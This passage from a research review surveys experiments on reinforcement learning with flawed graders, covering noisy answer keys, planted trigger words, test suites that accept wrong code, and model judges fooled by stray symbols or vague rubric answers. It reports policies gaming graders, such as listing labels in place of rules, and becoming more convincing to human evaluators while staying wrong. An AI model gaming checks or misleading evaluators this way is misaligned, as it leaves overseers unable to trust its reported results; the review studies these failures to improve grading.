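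Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild form of corruption because it only changes the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as e is below one half. Reversing single verdicts can also create advantages where there should be none. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, a correct grader gives them equal scores and the policy does not change. Reversing the whole group leaves the scores equal, but reversing one verdict gives a correct answer an advantage of −3.9. If the grader reverses 10% of verdicts independently, such errors affect about four in five of these groups. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing 10% of single verdicts reduced performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points in the same set of experiments.

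Rad and colleagues varied the two error rates separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs per setting and no penalty for diverging from the starting policy. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
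| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy fell much faster when J was below 0 than it rose when J was above 0. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may have written longer answers that hit the length limit. The training software scored such answers as zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

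At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict better results for the grader without false negatives, which did worse here. The gap in average advantage, J/σ, explains the result better, because false positives narrow it more than false negatives do while most of the policy's answers are wrong.

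*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found the reverse.

That study trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. False negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. The two results may be compatible, because false negatives become the more harmful error once most of the policy's answers are correct. Small Qwen models probably reach that point on GSM8K much sooner than a 3-billion-parameter model does on hard Python problems.

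In the GSM8K experiments, extra computation also did not close the gap between training with noisy graders and training with correct ones. This is evidence against the theory that random errors affect only the speed of learning, but it is not decisive, because the extra computation went into generating more answers per question, while the theory's prediction is about training for longer.

### Whether to favour precision or J

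Gupta and Joshi describe an open disagreement about which measure engineers should try to improve when they adjust a grader. They cite Plesner and colleagues in favour of precision and Rad and colleagues in favour of J.

The case for precision is weaker than it first appeared. Plesner and colleagues trained two policies, one with a 4-billion-parameter judge and the other with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct answers, but the smaller judge had lower precision, and the policy trained with it peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the other policy. However, each judge graded a different policy's answers, and precision falls when a policy gets worse, so the poor training may have partly caused the low precision.

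They also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, but the design could not separate the two. For each group, the grader decided once whether to accept all wrong answers, with probability b, and once whether to reject all correct ones, with probability a. If only one of these happens, all the tested answers get the same score and the comparison between right and wrong disappears. The effect on the advantages is therefore:

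- unchanged with probability (1 − a)(1 − b)
- reversed with probability ab
- erased with probability a + b − 2ab

Swapping the false-negative and false-positive rates made no consistent difference to the policy's score. With rates of 50% and 5%, the policy scored 0.896 when false negatives were more common and 0.878 when false positives were. With rates of 50% and 15%, it scored higher when false positives were more common. These differences can only be chance, and the revised version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* does not conclude from them that either kind of error is generally preferable.

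For random errors, J is a better guide than precision. Suppose a policy is right 10% of the time. A strict grader that accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones has perfect precision, a J of 0.3 and an advantage gap of 1.76. A lenient grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a precision of 51%, but its J is 0.85 and its gap is 2.19, so the policy learns faster from it. Precision also changes with the policy, and the same lenient grader would have a precision of 99% if the policy were right 90% of the time.

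The answer changes if the lenient grader's false positives share a trigger, because the grader might then lose its high J within a few dozen steps.

### Planted triggers in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same task. Their policies solved sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated new sums for every training step, so a policy could not improve by memorising answers. In each of the 500 steps, the policy answered 64 sums four times each. The researchers set the difficulty so that the two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct grader.

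The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Grader | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
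| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well short of its best when half of its correct answers were rejected. Systematic false negatives did little damage because the policies learned to avoid the marker. Even the grader that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning. But the grader that accepted "python" ruined both models, even though its false-positive rate was very low at first.

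The near-miss grader and the "Certainly" grader both led to plateaus because their false-positive rates approached 100%, which left the policies nothing to learn from. The policies could still do the sums. Given 16 attempts, Qwen trained with the "Certainly" grader solved 90.0% of them at least once, compared with 91.0% after correct training. The "Certainly"-trained model's gain over the untrained model is also smaller than the table suggests, because the untrained Qwen already reached 53.3% accuracy when the researchers made its sampling less random.

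The pattern held in three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but not for every starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty grader did not harm it. But the near-miss grader, which only made the main models plateau, made this one collapse unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%. The researchers think the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

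### Conditional advantage

Any language model can write the single words "Certainly" and "python", and the grader accepted both every time, but the policies wrote different things around them. Policies trained with the "Certainly" grader opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Those trained with the "python" grader wrote something resembling a Python program, followed by an invented output. One such answer to the sum above ended with −33.0534, while the correct result is 79.637.

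Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage. For a trigger t, let Sₜ be the set of sampled answers that contain it, and let A*(y) be the advantage that a correct grader would give answer y. Then:

C(t) = (sum of A*(y) over all answers y in Sₜ) ÷ (number of answers in Sₜ)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a question are correct. Each correct answer has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If two answers contain the trigger and one is correct, C(t) is +0.58. It is positive because half of the answers with the trigger are correct, compared with a quarter of all answers to the question. If both are wrong, C(t) is −0.58.

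The researchers chose three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. Tokens are the word-like units that language models read and write. The researchers trained a separate policy with each of 51 phrases as the trigger. Of these phrases, 29 had a positive conditional advantage and 22 had a negative one.

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | C(t) | True reward after training |
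|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrase "to the result" is normal in descriptions of addition, so the policy kept adding correctly as the phrase spread. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat those instructions over and over instead of answering.

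The trigger's starting frequency also matters. A common trigger earns rewards from the first steps, before the policy has learned much arithmetic. A less common one competes with correct answers, which are quickly becoming more frequent. It spreads if it tends to appear in good answers, and eventually earns rewards by itself, but learning the task makes it rarer if it tends to appear in bad ones. This happened with "let me verify", which had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was about half as common. The policy finished nearly as accurate as one trained with a correct grader.

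"Rare" in this experiment means about one answer in twenty. The results therefore provide little evidence about a trigger that starts at one answer in a million. Such a trigger might never appear, or might appear late, when the remaining questions are hard and yield few correct answers to learn from.

### A smaller error that did more harm

The near-miss grader accepted both overestimates and underestimates. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, leaving only overestimates or only underestimates. The new grader began with a lower false-positive rate, but training went worse, especially for OLMo.

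Suppose the right answer is 1,000 and the tolerance is 10%. The original grader accepts anything from 900 to 1,100. A policy that makes errors in both directions does best by aiming for 1,000, so the reward still favours accurate arithmetic. If the grader accepts only 1,000 to 1,100, a policy that aims for 1,000 will land outside the accepted range about half the time it makes an error. Aiming for 1,050 is safer, even though the answer will nearly always be wrong. The researchers also suspect that the one-sided grader pushed policies towards consistent over- or underestimation.

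Comparing error rates would have ranked these graders in the wrong order. Comparing J would have done the same, because both graders accept every correct answer and the one-sided grader accepts fewer wrong ones.

### Wrong reference answers

A mistake in an answer key is systematic but not exploitable, because the wrong answer earns no reward on other questions. The mistake also makes the grader reject the right answer.

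Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how much errors in the answer key harm training. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against a key made up of the model's own wrong answers and reported surprisingly small drops in performance. Zhu and Kang checked that key and found that at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the software failed to recognise an equivalent form. They removed these, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers in the key.

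Training on a key in which every reference answer was wrong left accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on a clean key. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, averaging 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. The policy received 149% more reward from the fully wrong key than from the clean one because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its single-attempt accuracy was still slightly higher than before training, but when given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

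The J rule predicts a worse outcome, because a grader with an entirely wrong key accepts no correct answers and some wrong ones, so J is negative and accuracy should fall towards zero. That may well happen on the training questions, but the benchmark questions were different and had no shared trigger to carry the errors across. The policy probably carried over the habit of finishing with a properly formatted answer. A reward for format alone worked at least as well as the wrong key.

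Replacing the key with random whole numbers did much more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The policy could match the random key only by chance. Because GRPO gives its largest advantages to rare successes, these chance matches may have strongly influenced training.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that training tolerates more errors than Zhu and Kang found. It replaced some answers in the key with the model's most frequent wrong answers. In most settings, results stayed close to those of clean training when up to 30% of the key was wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, while Llama got worse starting at 50%. The two papers disagree partly over what counts as a small loss, since a drop of a point or two could be described as "close" to clean training in one and as damage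 in the other.

Human mistakes in an answer key can reduce accuracy about as much as artificial ones. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 they found to be faulty. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

### Gains from random rewards

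Some of these experiments may overstate how much a policy learned from its grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

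Random rewards have a J of 0, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that they carry no information about correctness. The improvement must therefore come from something already in the model or from the training procedure.

One proposed explanation for the gains under random rewards is clipping, GRPO's limit on what a single update can gain. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping strengthens whatever the model already favours, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. It adds that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format, so a poorly chosen prompt can lower the starting score and make later gains look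 larger.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic and found that correct rewards clearly helped, while random and incorrect rewards produced no gain or small, unstable ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

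*Probe with Participation Trophies* points instead to how far the model's earlier training had progressed. Early versions of a model barely improved under any reward. Later versions improved under correct rewards, but only some of the most developed versions reached high accuracy under random rewards. Each of these explanations may account for part of the gain.

This dispute affects how to interpret the results of Lv and colleagues. They also trained Qwen-2.5-7B with a grader that rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers, so it accepted every wrong answer containing a suitable phrase. The model still reached a peak accuracy of over 70%. If this grader could raise accuracy almost as far as a correct one, much of the rise from 5% to 72% under reversed rewards may also have come from bringing out skills the model already had. The model did need some consistent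 signal, because it did not improve when half the rewards were reversed.

A rise in accuracy under a faulty grader is therefore weak evidence that the grader was good enough. A more convincing experiment would include runs with random and format-only rewards, use questions newer than the model, and test several model families. The collapse under the "python" grader is less open to this objection because the sums were new and accuracy fell far below its starting point in both families.

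### From planted errors to real graders

A planted trigger usually works every time, which may be uncommon in practice. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. A real grader that wrongly rewards a trick most of the time, but not always, could therefore do far less damage than the main experiments suggest.

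Some triggers are also harder to produce than a word. In another set of runs, the grader accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the errors only delayed training. The exceptions were wide ranges and ranges near 300 tokens, the length the policy's answers tended towards anyway.

The experiments do not test how a policy finds the trigger, because researchers picked words they knew the policy would write. The results can therefore show what happens after a policy finds a fault, but not how often policies find faults in real graders. The word triggers also depended only on the answer, while real errors can depend on the question too.

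Real graders may have several faults at once, and the effects of those faults do not simply add up. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rule against English, with the rule against English taking priority when the two conflicted. With this grader, Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed, but OLMo collapsed completely.

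## Experiments with the natural errors of tests, model judges and people

Ordinary graders make errors that nobody planted, and a policy may never find these errors or may gain nothing from them. A researcher can measure the errors' effect by training two copies of the same policy, one with an ordinary grader and the other with a more thorough one.

### Short and long test suites

Zhang (2026) made this comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* using MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more tests per problem. One group of policies trained with the original tests as the grader, and the other with only the additional tests. Both groups used the same 250 problems, starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct) and five random seeds, and both trained for 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang set the main criteria for success before collecting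 the data.

During training, 58.8% of attempts passed the original tests and 50.4% passed the additional tests, so the policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more proxy reward. Zhang then tested both groups on 292 new problems, scoring their answers with additional tests only. The policies trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind. The 90% interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

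The result is less reassuring because the policies learned little. Both groups improved by only 2 to 3 points on new problems from MBPP and by less than 2 points on those from another benchmark, HumanEval+. A loss of 0.74 points would be about a third of the average gain.

In the first group, 2,821 attempts passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, about 15% of all rewarded attempts. Some of these programs were correct and failed only because the additional tests also have faults. In one problem, the task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters, and the tests give 0 as the answer for "Aaa" when the right answer is 1. Other tests use inputs that the problem rules out, or require one particular answer where the problem's wording allows several. Zhang classified all 2,821 attempts under written rules and found that 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval of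 36% to 61%. The share was 68.8% under an earlier version of the rules, and it fell as the audit found more faults in the additional tests.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models. The truly wrong share was 45.4% for deepseek-coder-1.3b and 62.8% for Llama-3.2-1B, though the audit of the Llama programs was less thorough. The average loss on new problems stayed within the 1.5-point margin for both models, but Llama's results on the MBPP problems alone were too uncertain to show that its loss there was within the margin.

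The share of rewarded attempts that were false positives also stayed roughly flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It was flat for Llama too, and fell slightly for deepseek-coder. In new 800-step runs with these two models, with three seeds each, the share did not grow either. The deepseek-coder runs could have detected a fairly small rise, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

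### Selection of existing errors

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. Sampling 16 programs per problem before training was enough to predict where the grader would reward wrong code. Problems where more of the accepted samples failed the additional tests later produced more false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 training problems flagged this way, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

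The trained models' wrong programs also resembled those from before training. Zhang examined 11 recurring faults, each with a characteristic wrong output. For 9 of the 11, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among the trained models'. For the largest fault, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the policies had not settled on one piece of code that passed. A search for common ways of cheating a test suite found none.

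The replicator equation from the earlier section on mathematical models predicts that wrong programs will stay a constant share of accepted programs here, because the original tests for each problem always accept both the correct programs and certain wrong ones. That share can change only if the policy carries over a skill or a trick from other problems.

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive advantage and the group pushed the policy towards wrong code. However, these false positives resemble mistakes in an answer key, because a program that gives the wrong answer to one problem is no use on the next.

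On 47 new problems with weak original tests, policies trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind. This is weak evidence of harm because Zhang found the difference only after seeing the data, five problems accounted for 60% of it, and it was reversed for deepseek-coder.

### A logic checker that accepts lists

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the policy found a trick that worked on every question in a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train as eastbound or not. The policy must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the checker tests only whether an answer gives the right label to each train in the question. A policy can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which requires no reasoning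 because the question already contains the labels.

To detect such lists, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the change, but a list of the old names does not.

They then trained two copies of OLMo-3 7B for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. With the original checker, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the checker's error caused the listing, though there was only one run per checker.

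Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 tasks. The table covers the hardest 250.

| Model | Tasks solved with a real rule | Tasks answered with a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
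| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-4o and OLMo-3 32B almost never found a rule, but they did not list labels either, so being unable to solve the task is not enough to make a model list labels. As far as the researchers could tell, all the models that listed labels had undergone reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. OLMo-3.1 had more of this training than OLMo-3 and produced 13 lists across the full set of tasks, while OLMo-3 produced none. The researchers had to assume how OpenAI's models were trained, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the pair of training runs.

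### Rules and models that grade mathematics

Rule-based graders for mathematics tend to make the opposite mistake: they reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used graders on answers from a strong open model. Almost everything the graders accepted was correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, such as 45° where the answer key had π/4. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

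A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Huang and colleagues therefore built combined graders in which a small model rechecks any answer the rules reject. They also fine-tuned one of the small models on examples of correct grading. The table shows how the graders performed on a fixed set of answers and whether a Qwen2.5-7B policy exploited them in training.

| Grader | Precision | Correct answers accepted | Exploited |
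|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | No |
| Rules and a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 98.6% | 96.8% | No |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 97.3% | Yes |
| Rules and xVerify-3B, a specialised grader | 99.2% | 97.7% | No |

With the model that had not been fine-tuned, the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. With the fine-tuned model, the proxy reward jumped at about step 450, while a separate check by GPT-4o showed the true reward falling steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, and its accuracy collapsed. The same happened from about step 400 on a second set of mathematics problems and from about step 200 on science questions. Gupta and Joshi report that policies in other experiments also converged on empty or nearly empty answers that a model judge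 accepted.

An engineer could not have seen this weakness from the table. The fixed set of answers came from a competent model's attempts to solve the problems, so it was a poor test of how the graders would treat meaningless answers. Huang and colleagues later tested the graders on 471 problems with wrong answers designed to fool them. Stray symbols fooled the fine-tuned model 29.5% of the time and the original model 23.6% of the time, but fooled xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, only 0.2% of the time.

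The original model was therefore almost as easy to fool as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to do so. That is hard to accept without more evidence, because the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned model, and a single symbol is easy to write. The trick may instead have earned too little reward. A symbol that passes a quarter of the time earns less than real attempts once the policy solves more than a quarter of the problems. The policy may also have found a more reliable version of the trick for the fine-tuned model but not for the original, and chance differences between runs may have contributed.

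### Model judges with rubrics

Open-ended questions in medicine and science rarely have a single correct answer, so engineers often give a model judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. The proxy reward is the total weight of the criteria the judge considers satisfied, divided by the weight of all the criteria.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, checked the policies' answers. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, mostly by giving credit where the panel did not. The strong judge disagreed on about 8% in each subject.

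Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the last check. They then calculated:

share of wrong new credits = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all new credits)

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

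This share can rise even if the number of wrong credits stays constant, because real improvements run out as training continues. It is therefore not directly comparable with Zhang's figure, which counts all rewarded attempts. Other results are more direct evidence that the errors accumulated. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, counting the criteria that the training judge credits but a stronger judge rejects.

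Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types of roughly equal size. The judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion (such as one of two required facts), for something the answer only implied, or for a related claim in place of the required one. The proportions hardly changed during training. As in the MBPP experiment, the policy kept to the existing kinds of error, but here it produced more and more of them. It could do this because an answer that touches vaguely on many topics can receive wrong credits on almost any question.

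The strong judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics, which is one of omitted goals rather than scoring errors. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. One policy was trained with the strong judge on medical questions. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred this policy's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

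Each of these results comes from a single training run. The panel may miss some of the same errors as the judges it was checking, though it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with one another.

### People and models of their preferences

Developers also train policies to produce answers that people approve of, usually grading the answers with a cheaper proxy for human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a policy's wrong answers harder for people to detect.

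The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, now several generations old. The first answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a model of human judgements, trained either on this task or on general preferences between chatbot replies. The second wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

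Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows false-positive rates on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
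| Model of general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the evaluators approved more answers without getting better ones. Policies trained on the true reward became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seem to have caused the increase in approved wrong answers.

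The question-answering model invented evidence even before training, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing and it contradicted itself less. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluators could easily see that it was wrong. Behaviour that exploited the stand-in also misled real people, although the policy never trained on these evaluators' verdicts.

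The evaluators spent as much time on the trained policies' answers as on answers from before training, so carelessness does not explain the result. However, the time limits probably made errors more common, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more expert evaluators would have done better.

An earlier study measured the same kind of decline without human error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, true reward rose and then fell. The gain in true reward from reinforcement learning follows d × (α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, true reward peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and returns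 to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula gives the size of the decline but not which errors cause it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study also did not establish a clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

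### Whether structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of errors a grader makes matters more than how often it makes them. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger do limited damage.

Among the experiments with natural errors, the mathematics graders are the best evidence for this. The two graders built on the same small model differed by 0.3 points in precision and 0.5 points in the share of correct answers accepted, yet one run improved on rule-based grading and the other collapsed. The original MBPP tests had a precision of about 85% on the untrained model's programs, or perhaps 92% if half of the apparent false positives were correct. That is lower than the precision of either mathematics grader, but training on the tests did no measurable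 harm. The comparison between mathematics and programming is rough because the policies and tasks differed.

The rubric experiments suggest the opposite. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mixture of error types was nearly the same for both, and exploitation grew only under the weak judge. Gupta and Joshi themselves cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

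Both results make sense if what matters is how often the grader accepts a particular behaviour that the policy can produce. An overall error rate averages over many behaviours, so it can be low even when one trick almost always passes, as with the fine-tuned mathematics grader. A better judge can also make the same kinds of mistake as a weak one but less often, so that honest work scores higher on average than the trick. The review's claim is therefore a sound warning against relying on overall error rates, but it does not show that lowering them is unimportant.

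Gupta and Joshi's reasoning also risks being circular, because they list the false positives in MBPP among the errors that a policy cannot exploit, and their evidence is that the policies did not exploit them. The classification itself comes from Egashira and colleagues' controlled experiment, and the review compares only the direction of other studies' results, not the size of the effects. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the agreement among them may partly reflect the characteristics of one model family.

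### Triggers, task length, model size and training time

The experiments disagree about whether exploitation grows, and they differ in several ways at once.

| Grader | Policy size (parameters) | Behaviour wrongly accepted | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MBPP tests | 1 to 1.5 billion | Wrong programs, each for one problem | No |
| Logic checker | 7 billion | Lists of labels, on any task | Yes |
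| Fine-tuned mathematics grader | 7 billion | Symbols or meaningless text, on any question | Yes |
| Weak rubric judge | 7 to 32 billion | Partial or vague coverage of criteria | Yes |
| Stand-ins for human approval | 7 billion | Convincing arguments, and programs that pass simple tests | Yes |

The explanation that best fits this pattern is whether a single habit could trigger reward on many questions. Such a habit existed where exploitation grew, but none appeared on MBPP. A trigger must also be easy enough to find. To study this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted known biases into a rubric judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases and never exploited the other two.

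Task length is a weaker explanation. Zhang cites a study of coding agents in which the gap between apparent and real success widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, and MBPP programs are only a few lines long. But the lists of labels and the stray symbols were short answers to fairly short questions. Difficulty may matter more than length. Across all the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 458 lists appeared in the harder half of the tasks and only 40 in the easier half. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, much like the original MBPP tests, and the policy learned to pass them without becoming more accurate. Their problems were much harder than those in MBPP. In the main MBPP experiment, about half of the attempts were correct, and honest work was already well rewarded.

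Small models can exploit a grader. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.7 billion parameters collapsed under a planted trigger, so size alone cannot explain why Zhang's policies did not. In the rubric experiments, size made little difference between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Among OpenAI's models, the smallest listed labels most often, probably because it could solve few of the hard tasks. Larger models' mistakes, however, may be harder to detect. Zhang asked two much stronger models to tell false positives from correct programs. Their AUCs were 0.89 and 0.79 on the small policy's programs, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on programs they had written themselves. They did no better on each other's programs, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the programs and not in judging their own work. The comparison with the small policy's programs is only suggestive, because the two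 sets of programs were separate collections.

Training time is hard to compare in steps because the number of attempts per step varies widely. Zhang's counts imply about 16 attempts per step, or about 6,400 in a 400-step run, with each of the 250 problems coming up only about three times. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 attempts per step, so their policy had made about 3.7 million by the time it began to exploit the fine-tuned grader. Even Zhang's 800-step runs included only about 12,800 attempts.

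That many answers can be enough for an exploit to spread when its trigger is common. Egashira and colleagues' policies also produced 12,800 answers in their first 50 steps, and by then the near-miss grader was accepting almost every wrong answer. If the untrained models had often used a trick that worked across MBPP problems, it would probably have spread. A trick that appears once in 100,000 attempts would most likely not have appeared at all, so Zhang's result is weak evidence about what might happen in a much longer run.

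## Audits of graders and observation of frontier models

These experiments cover a small sample of the graders that developers use. Auditors have looked for false positives in many other graders, mostly without training a policy. An audit needs a supply of wrong answers and a reliable way to check that the ones the grader accepts are truly wrong, and its result depends on how the auditors choose each.

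### Test suites for software repair

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from public Python projects. Each task includes a description of a real fault, called an issue, and requires a patch, which is a code change that fixes it. The grader runs the project's tests on the patched code. The reference patch is the fix that the project's developers adopted. R2E-Gym is a similar set that engineers use for training.

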